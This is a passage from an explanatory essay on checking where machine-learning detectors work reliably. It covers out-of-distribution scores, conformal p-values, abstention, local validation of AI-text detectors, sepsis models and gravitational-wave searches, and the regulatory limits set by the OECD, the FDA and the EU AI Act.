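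The measurements in real images are not independent, but the hull test fails for them too. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) describes an experiment on images with 150,528 dimensions. With fewer than 150 of these kept, almost every test image already lay outside the hull of the training images. The paper also cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. In high dimensions, a new point will almost certainly lie outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

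Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will be right, since these models perform well on inputs that are nearly all outside it. That seems correct, because a random test image from the same source as the training images is within the operating regime by design, whether or not it is inside the hull.

One attempt to fix this is to measure distance between learned features instead of pixels. A network turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and computes its class scores from them. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values but should barely change its features, so distances between features reflect content better. The hull test still fails with features. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from the 512 in a trained network. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test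 images were inside the hull, but with 30 only 1% were. A distance test is less strict, because an image can be just outside the hull and still be close to many training images.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for recognising out-of-distribution inputs with a classifier that has already been trained. Three common ones are:

highest class probability = the largest softmax confidence

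energy score = ln(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Mahalanobis distance = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

In the last formula, f is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c in the training data, and C describes how the features vary within classes. An input counts as unfamiliar if its highest probability is low, its energy score is low, or its Mahalanobis distance is high.

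Softmax gives the same probabilities for class scores of 20, 15 and 14 as for scores of −20, −25 and −26, but the energy score is about 20 for the first set and −20 for the second.

Mahalanobis distance measures each difference against the usual variation. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a difference of 5 is large for the first and unremarkable for the second. For the fitted line, leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where n is the number of data points used to fit the line and D is the Mahalanobis distance from a single centre.

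In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared such scores on three networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar images were also accepted. The unfamiliar images included SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's, and iNaturalist, whose pictures are easier to tell from ImageNet's.

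| Score | Accepted from SSB-Hard | Accepted from iNaturalist | Accepted, average of five sets | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83% | 52% | 66% | 0.81 |
| Energy | 86% | 64% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 89% | 57% | 63% | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis | 85% | 48% | 63% | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 78% | 22% | 47% | 0.88 |
| MahaVar | 76% | 16% | 45% | 0.89 |

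Mahalanobis++ first rescales every list of features to the same length. MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, also uses the fact that a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others. The improvement on iNaturalist is substantial, but even the best score accepted three quarters of the SSB-Hard images. Kim and Yoon also tuned MahaVar on a sample of unfamiliar images from the same source as one of the five test sets, and a hospital would not have such a sample of the unfamiliar images it will later receive.

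(Researchers usually call these acceptance rates "FPR@95". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so the same label there means the share of familiar inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.)

The best score also depends on the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked about 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. Kim and Yoon report that a score called ASH-S was among the best on one network but had an AUC of 0.23 on another, far worse than guessing. A developer who changes the network therefore has to test the score again.

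Test sets can make a score look better or worse than it is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning eleven existing test sets lowered the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 22.6% to 12.2%, so many apparent mistakes had come from faults in the sets. On its new set, drawn from ImageNet's validation images, none of the 21 scores brought the rate below 64.4% on any network. One network that accepted 21% of unfamiliar images on the other sets accepted 65% on this one. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that part of a reported improvement in detection disappeared with a different set of unfamiliar images.

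### What theory rules out

These failures are partly unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance on every kind of unfamiliar input, however much data it has.

Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs are half type A and half type B, and that half of all the inputs a detector will receive are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs all look like type A in one hospital and like type B in another. The best rule for the first hospital is to reject every input that looks like type A, which is a mistake only for the familiar As, or 25% of inputs. The same rule is wrong for 75% of inputs in the second hospital. Because the familiar data are identical in both hospitals, the developer can't use them to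 determine which rule to choose, however much data there is.

Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap between inputs inside and outside the range, detection with a common family of neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also prove that detection is learnable under some narrower conditions, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

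Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This improves the theory but may not help a hospital much, because a hospital that doesn't know which case it is in can't tell whether it has enough data.

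### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that class probability and feature distance don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A low class probability means that the model is unsure which known class to choose, and a large feature distance means that the input produced unusual features.

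An unfamiliar input can produce normal features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537. For a set of striped textures, the scores based on class probabilities did no better than guessing.

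A model can also have low confidence on a familiar input. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model's confidence is rightly low. Scores based on class probabilities poorly separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of about 0.6.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. It still made mistakes on the harder sets, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two apart. The scores may also use the available information badly. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and a developer can't choose them without knowing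 what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

A hospital with a new scanner wants to know whether the detector's error rates still hold, and a good detector might work just as well on the new images. Developers try to make models insensitive to changes such as noise or a different camera, so a score based on the model's output may miss those changes or flag images that the model handles correctly. Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also reduce its accuracy, as it did by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes in one of Li and colleagues' experiments.

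The objection is a convincing reason not to treat these scores as a measure of reliability, but they can still be useful. An imperfect score may stop a knee X-ray from reaching a pneumonia detector, and MahaVar rejected 84% of the iNaturalist pictures. However, a scan that passes could still lie outside the tested range.

### Conformal p-values

None of these scores comes with a threshold that guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal p-values supply one by comparing a new input with a calibration set. With n known negatives:

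p = (1 + number of known negatives that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose a school has 99 essays that it knows people wrote and that the developer did not use to build the detector. If three of them score at least as high as a new essay, the new essay's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If none do, the p-value is 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 essays. A school that wants to limit false alarms to one in a thousand needs at least 999 such essays.

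As with a threshold set just above a school's highest-scoring essay, the guarantee follows from counting, because a new human-written essay of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. A school that flags only essays with p = 0.01 will therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of human-written essays on average. This works for any detector, however poor, because the argument uses only the order of the scores. (A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that a person wrote the essay. That also depends on the prevalence and the true positive rate.)

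The argument requires the new essay to be exchangeable with the known negatives, meaning that every ordering of the 100 essays is equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026) states the same condition. The condition fails if the calibration essays are informal and the new one is a formal report. Perhaps 6% of human-written formal reports would outscore all 99 calibration essays, and the school would wrongly flag them even though each would have a p-value of 0.01.

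Statisticians have extended the method to cases where only the mix of inputs changes. If the school expects more formal essays in future, it could give those in its calibration set more weight. It would have to estimate the new mix, and it couldn't make this adjustment if the set contained no formal essays.

Even when the condition holds, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the school might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that a user with an unlucky set can have too many false alarms for as long as they use it. If a school flags only essays that outscore all 99 negatives, the chance that its true false positive rate exceeds r is (1 − r)⁹⁹. So about 37% of such schools would have a rate above 1%, and about 14% would have one above 2%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen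 share of users, such as 90%, but can catch fewer targets.

Bates and colleagues mainly use p-values to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A hospital could do this by calculating the Mahalanobis distance of each of 99 scans like those in its detector's validation study. A new scan with a greater distance than all 99 gets a p-value of 0.01, and the hospital rejects it. Exchangeability is much less of a problem here, because a false alarm now means rejecting a scan from the tested population, and such a scan is exchangeable with the other 99. The hospital will therefore reject at most 1% of scans from that population on average. It has no such guarantee about how many scans from outside the population it will catch.

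### Abstention and its cost

A detector abstains when it gives no verdict on an input that looks unfamiliar. Someone must then examine the input or leave the question open.

Suppose a hospital has scans of 10,000 healthy patients, 9,500 of a familiar kind and 500 of an unfamiliar kind. Its detector has a false positive rate of 1% on the familiar scans and 6% on the unfamiliar ones, so it raises 95 + 30 = 125 false alarms. The hospital then adds a filter that matches MahaVar's average performance on the image benchmark, accepting 95% of familiar scans and 45% of unfamiliar ones. The filter rejects 475 familiar scans and 275 unfamiliar ones. If the error rates on the accepted scans stay the same, the detector now raises about 104 false alarms.

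The hospital has avoided 21 false alarms, but a radiologist has to read 750 more scans without the detector, even though most of those scans were suitable for it. If the false positive rate on unfamiliar scans were 60%, the same 750 readings would avoid about 170 false alarms. So whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how badly the detector performs on unfamiliar inputs, which usually nobody has measured.

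A filter's usefulness depends partly on whether it finds the inputs that the model gets wrong. *MOOD* (2026) tested this for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 combinations of model and data, every score that had no access to labelled unfamiliar examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of guessing. The scores achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over abstaining at random. These results may not carry over to medical scans, but they show that a filter can reject many inputs and still miss most of the unreliable predictions.

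A detector that abstains on ambiguous inputs can look more accurate than it is, because its error rate covers only the inputs it classified. A buyer therefore needs to know both the error rate and the share of inputs on which the detector abstained.

The consequences of rejecting an input also depend on what the detector is for. If a text detector rejects an essay, the teacher can mark it without the tool. If a gun detector rejects images from a dark car park, nobody may be watching that camera. In a hospital, a filter is likely to reject scans from patients with unusual anatomy or implants more often than other patients' scans, so these patients may wait longer for a result.

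## How to check a detector where it is used

Users can measure a detector's error rates on a collection of their own inputs, even if they can't tell whether a particular essay or scan lies outside the tested range. The hard part is finding inputs whose true answers they know.

### Known negatives

To measure false positives, the user runs known negatives through the detector exactly as in normal use and counts how many it flags. For detectors of AI-written text, many institutions already have suitable documents in their archives from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

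*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the study treated essays from the first three years as known negatives. The table gives the share of essays flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

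| Detector and label | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants, 2020 | Applicants, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 11.9% |

A university that accuses applicants needs the false positive rate per applicant, which is several times higher than the rate per essay. If 1.4% of human-written essays are flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in five essays is 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, close to the 6.3% in the table.

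The way users prepare the text also affects the results. The researchers removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks before running the detectors. This cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A university that measured its false positive rate on clean text but then submitted essays with the questions still attached would be using the detector outside its tested range.

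*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes an open version of Pangram whose threshold gave a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. It flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 flagged two of the same pages, and the open version flagged neither of those two, which suggests that the open version's flags were mistakes and not early AI text.

In the full set of old pages, the open detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Its false positives clustered within websites, so it may have been responding to page templates. Binoculars, the detector that compares two models' predictions, flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages. On English-only pages, Binoculars flagged a smaller share than the open detector on .com sites (3.0% against 5.2%) but a larger share on .edu sites (4.9% against 2.2%). The better choice therefore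 depends on which pages the user has.

Testing a detector on old documents can't show how it treats new human writing, which may differ because people pick up phrases from chatbots or try to avoid flags. Even before ChatGPT, the share of applicants whose writing Pangram labeled "AI" or "mixed" nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022. That rise is too large to be chance, but the labels can't show whether applicants' style had changed or some were already using AI tools.

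The web researchers had the same problem with pages from after 2021, because more flags could mean more AI text or more false positives. They allowed the detectors' error rates to change once after 2021 and estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Assuming no change gave an estimate of 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate drift continuously, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

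The remedy is to collect new known negatives, for example by having students write under supervision, but this is slow. One benchmark in the web study includes 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate would still be about 3% by the 3/n rule.

### Shifted records and planted signals

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Astronomers cannot shield a detector from these waves to record pure noise, so they have no archive of known negatives and create signal-free data from the real records instead.

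The LIGO observatory has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. A real gravitational wave reaches the two sites within about 10 milliseconds of each other, so a search looks for disturbances that occur at both almost together. If researchers shift one site's record by five seconds, real waves no longer line up, and any remaining coincidence is due to chance, as *Searching for intermediate mass ratio binary black hole mergers* (2025) explains. The paper repeats this with 2,000 different shifts.

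The result is a false alarm rate per unit of time:

false alarm rate = number of chance coincidences that score at least as high ÷ length of the background record

*A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (Chatterjee, Petulante and colleagues, 2026) applied a neural network called CASTOR to 95.3 days of LIGO data. One false alarm in that time is a rate of 3.84 a year, so the record was too short to show a rate as low as one a year. Ten shifted copies of the data gave about 2.61 years of background, which lowered the smallest measurable rate to about 0.39 a year.

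If a candidate scores higher than everything in the background, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of zero, even though a longer record might have contained a higher-scoring coincidence. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add one to the count, as in a conformal p-value, so the candidate gets a rate of 1 divided by the length of the background. Quoting a rate of one false alarm per thousand years then requires about a thousand years of background. In *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations describe a search that builds roughly that much from shifted data.

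A thousand years of shifted data reuses the same few months of noise, so it can't include a kind of disturbance that never occurred in those months. Shifting also separates disturbances that hit both sites at once, so the background would not include the false alarms they cause.

Chatterjee and colleagues checked their method by shifting five days of data 300 times and comparing the predicted false alarms with the unshifted record from five other days. Any difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. But five days of unshifted data can only test the rate of fairly common false alarms.

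To measure misses, researchers add simulated signals, called injections, to real noise and count how many the search finds. At one false alarm a month, CASTOR could detect mergers out to about 1,350 megaparsecs (4.4 billion light years), compared with 904 for GW-Whisper, an adaptation of OpenAI's speech-recognition model. GW-Whisper also found a smaller share of the nearest injections than of those somewhat farther away, which counting false alarms would not have revealed. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the model rescales each input in a way that distorts very loud signals.

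The injections and the background must go through the same procedure as the real candidates. *MADGRAV* (2026) describes a search in which every selection rule applies equally to all three, and no model scores data it has already seen. Otherwise the search could look better on its own background than on new data.

Schools and hospitals can plant positives too. A teacher could mix AI-written essays into a batch, and a hospital could include old scans with confirmed tumours. But the measured true positive rate applies only to the kind of target they planted, so a rate measured on essays from last year's language model may not hold for essays from this year's.

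### How a wrong rate corrupts a count

People often use detectors to count things, such as the share of essays that AI wrote. The flagged share mixes correct flags with false ones:

flagged share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

Here TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 6% of a university's essays. If its false positive rate is 1%, the share of essays written by AI is (6 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 5.6%. If its false positive rate is 5%, the share is (6 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1.2%. Among 10,000 essays, those shares are about 560 and 120 essays. A false positive rate of 7% would give a negative share, so one of the university's figures would have to be wrong.

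Errors in the true positive rate matter less when the target is rare. In the web study, the open Pangram detector's true positive rate on English benchmarks ranged from 66% to 100%. If the detector flags 6% of texts and its false positive rate is 1%, the true share of AI text is 7.7% at the lowest true positive rate and 5.1% at the highest.

A false positive rate borrowed from a benchmark can make the estimated share of AI text far too high. The open detector flagged 28.5% of the old bilingual pages, though almost none of them can have contained AI text, because they date from before 2022. With the benchmark's false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 72%, which the researchers measured on another benchmark, the formula gives an estimate that 39% of the pages contain AI text.

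### Correcting a count with a labelled sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to correct such a count without knowing either error rate. The user runs the detector on a large set of inputs, then finds the true answers for a small random sample and measures how far off the detector was:

estimate = average prediction on the large set + average of (truth − prediction) on the sample

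A detector's prediction is 1 if it flags the input and 0 otherwise. The truth is 1 if the target is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the detector flags 6% of 10,000 essays. The university investigates another 500, chosen at random from the same source. AI wrote six of them, and the detector flagged five of those six plus 25 human-written essays. Its 30 flags overstate the AI-written share of the sample by (30 − 6)/500, or 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6% gives an estimate that AI wrote 1.2% of the 10,000 essays.

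The method makes assumptions about the sample but none about how the detector works. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states two of them. The labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same population, and the model must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If teachers investigated only flagged essays, the sample would contain no misses, and the estimate would be too low.

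A poor detector can also make the estimate less precise. In the example, the university could have ignored the detector and reported that six of the 500 essays, or 1.2%, were AI-written. That estimate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, while the corrected one has a margin of about 2 because the 25 false flags add noise. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness and a remedy, which is to give the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

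The gain can be large when the detector is better and the target is more common. If AI had written 30% of the essays, and the detector had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points with the detector and 4 without it. The university would have to investigate more than 3,000 essays by hand to get a 1.6-point margin without the detector.

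Lab Manager's *How to Use AI for Discovery—without Leading Science Astray* describes a test on satellite images of the Amazon. The models were accurate overall on individual regions, but combining their outputs gave a badly skewed estimate of total deforestation. Having people label a small number of regions was enough to correct the estimate. Labels are much harder to get for essays, since a teacher may need drafts or an interview to find out who wrote one. The same correction would also fix only the estimated total, so it couldn't show which flagged students are innocent.

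### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside Epic published a large test of it.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, ran that test on Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Its true positive rate was therefore 33%, and its positive predictive value was 12%.

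These rates would also make the model nearly useless for counting cases. Its false positive rate was about 17%, not far below its true positive rate, and the correction formula divides by the difference between the two. With the exact rates, the formula gives the true share of 6.6%, but if the hospital had underestimated the false positive rate by one percentage point, the result would have been about 12%.

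Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. That objection is fair for results at any one threshold, but changing the threshold can't improve the AUC. STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients. The revised model also relied less on antibiotic orders, which may show only that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

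A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), found that the original model ranked patients well when the test included scores from the whole hospital stay. The model did little better than guessing when the test included only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A local test can therefore make a detector look more useful than it is if it includes scores that arrive too late to help.

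### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the detector on new patients as they arrive but hides its output from the staff who treat them. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to each patient. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial uses the live data feed, including any missing values and format changes.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested their model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing, but the infants' doctors did not see the bad predictions. The team traced the problem to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

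Hiding the model's output also keeps it from affecting the records used to check the model. Once doctors respond to alerts, a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, and a useful alert will look false in the records. Doctors may also run more tests on flagged patients, so they will find more disease in that group and overlook some cases the model missed. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit.

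Data that hospitals collect during normal use are harder to interpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes, but a company whose cars drive more miles, or on harder roads, will have more crashes to report. Similarly, a hospital that counts staff complaints about false alerts learns little about the false positive rate unless it also knows how many patients the detector scored and what share of false alerts staff complain about.

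### Drift

A detector that passes a local test may perform worse later, so users need to keep checking it. Some regulators require the maker or the user to do this. Confirmed diagnoses can take months to arrive, so many hospitals monitor the inputs. A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set, using measures such as patients' average age, the brightness of scans or the features that a network computes from the scans. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would easily explain.

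Whether such an alarm is raised depends on the number of inputs as well as the size of the change. Suppose the average age of patients rises by half a year, and ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. With 200 patients in each group, the difference is a third of its standard error, and the test will almost certainly miss it. With 20,000 in each group, the difference is more than three standard errors, and the test will probably raise an alarm. The detector's error rates may not have changed in either case.

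Drift in the inputs doesn't always raise a detector's error rate, because the detector may ignore the feature that changed. A virus mutation, for example, can raise the error rate even when the inputs haven't drifted. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested three drift-detection methods on chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. It concluded that a model's measured performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have drifted, and that the methods' success depended heavily on sample size.

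The number of alerts is just as ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports that daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The extra alerts may have been false positives caused by COVID-19. But hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

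A drift alarm is therefore a reason to label a fresh sample. Suppose a hospital's false positive rate was 1% in its silent trial, and each month it checks 1,000 new patients who turned out not to have the disease. If the rate hasn't changed, it should expect about ten flags a month. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, it has a 78% chance each month of catching a doubled rate. It also has about a 3% chance each month of investigating when nothing has changed, or 28% over a year, so it should check a second sample before switching the detector off.

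## How regulators and courts set the limits of use

Hospitals and schools that test a detector on their own inputs often do so by choice. Regulators and courts can require a written statement of where a model works, and can sometimes make users stop relying on it elsewhere. The limits they set vary in how exact they are and in whether the person reading a result can see them.

### A check on every chemical prediction

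Chemical regulators have an unusually thorough procedure. Companies can submit predictions from QSAR models in place of some laboratory tests. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 member countries, agreed five principles for such models. According to the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts
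2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data and predicts new cases
5. an explanation in terms of chemical mechanisms, if possible

These principles were not enough in practice, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. The framework therefore adds four conditions for each prediction: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose.

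If developers limit a model to certain ranges of physical and chemical properties and certain classes of organic chemical, a regulator should disregard its prediction for a substance from another class, even if all the substance's properties are within the ranges. The framework allows exceptions with a good reason, such as when nobody can test the substance but a number is still needed. If a substance is near the boundary, the regulator judges how uncertain the prediction is and whether that uncertainty is acceptable for the purpose. Approval for one purpose doesn't carry over to another.

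The framework also warns about negative results. Some models search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm. If such a model finds none, the substance may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned.

According to the framework, a model usually performs better within a narrower domain. A developer can therefore lower the reported error rate by excluding hard cases. The framework lets developers choose how to define the domain, but requires enough detail for someone else to check whether a substance falls inside it.

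The regulator who reads the result can therefore see the boundary. The company submits a form for each prediction, and ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, expects the company to explain, for example, that one of two predictions was outside the domain and did not count. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, published in 2024, adds a form for results that rely on several predictions. This paperwork is practical for one substance at a time, but a police officer with a new face match has far less time.

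### Cars and aircraft

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineering body. At level 3 of the standard's scale of automation, a car that reaches the edge of its domain prompts a person to take over. At level 4, it must be able to reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without help.

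United Nations Regulation 157 requires cars that steer themselves on motorways to detect when they are about to leave their permitted conditions and signal the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car slows down in its lane and switches on its hazard lights.

A limit that appears only in the manual is much weaker than one the system enforces. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for limited-access roads, but drivers could also switch it on on roads with cross traffic. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as causes. It also said that Tesla's failure to restrict the system to its intended conditions had contributed.

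For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks makers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established the system's performance. The system should pass this information to its users. A gun detector built this way might tell staff that a scene was darker than any in its tests. Such a system can only warn about conditions it can measure. Speed and location are easy to check, but scores meant to identify unfamiliar images often miss them.

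### One device for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage blood vessels in the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this disease, diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorisation defined its use closely:

- **Target:** more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no other eye disease.
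- **Patients:** adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people who are pregnant, have symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.
- **Camera:** the Topcon NW400.
- **Image quality:** the software checks the photographs and gives no verdict if they are inadequate.

If the pictures pass, the software either recommends referral to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

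The main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. It compared the software's verdicts with those of a specialist centre that used more detailed images. For 819 patients, both were available:

| | Disease present (198) | Disease absent (621) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 |

The true positive rate was 87%, the false positive rate 10% and the positive predictive value 73%. In a practice where 5% of patients had the disease, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 30%. The software could not produce a result for another 33 patients, about 4% of those with a specialist result.

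The person using the device can see some of these limits. If a picture is blurred, the software prompts the user to take a better one instead of giving a diagnosis. But it can't tell from a photograph of the retina that a patient is pregnant, so staff have to ask patients to apply that limit.

### Changes, monitoring and use outside the label

An FDA authorisation applies to a particular version of a device. The maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. Developers may want to retrain an AI model often, so in December 2022 Congress allowed them to submit a change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. For instance, a maker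 could plan to support a second camera and commit to limits on error rates for its pictures. Extending the device to children would more likely require a new review.

Monitoring is less systematic. Makers must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices do not have to, even though IDx-DR was designed for primary care. A rise in false positives would rarely show up in these reports, because an unnecessary specialist appointment is not a serious injury. The FDA can order follow-up studies for some devices, and in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

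The label limits what the maker can promote, but US law lets a doctor use a legally marketed device on any patient, for any condition, within a legitimate doctor–patient relationship. A 20-year-old could therefore receive the same printed result as a 50-year-old, with no note that the trial covered only the older patient's age group.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including remote face recognition, some uses in education and AI in many medical devices. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider, usually the developer, intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use.

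Under Article 13 of the EU's amended AI Act, the provider's instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also include performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. These requirements come close to a legal description of an operating regime, though "when appropriate" is open to interpretation. The article doesn't mention false positive rates, and accuracy alone can be misleading. If machines wrote 2% of a university's essays, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

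Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it works. Any input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Police may not base a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone solely on a face search of recorded images.

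Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them. But only the institution is told about the system's limits, and these two articles don't require those limits to appear beside each result. A student could learn that a university had used a detector without learning that nobody had tested it on writing like theirs.

None of these high-risk duties had taken effect by December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national systems for assessing products were late. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

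| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the start of enforcement for the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and the deadline for certain existing systems to mark synthetic content |
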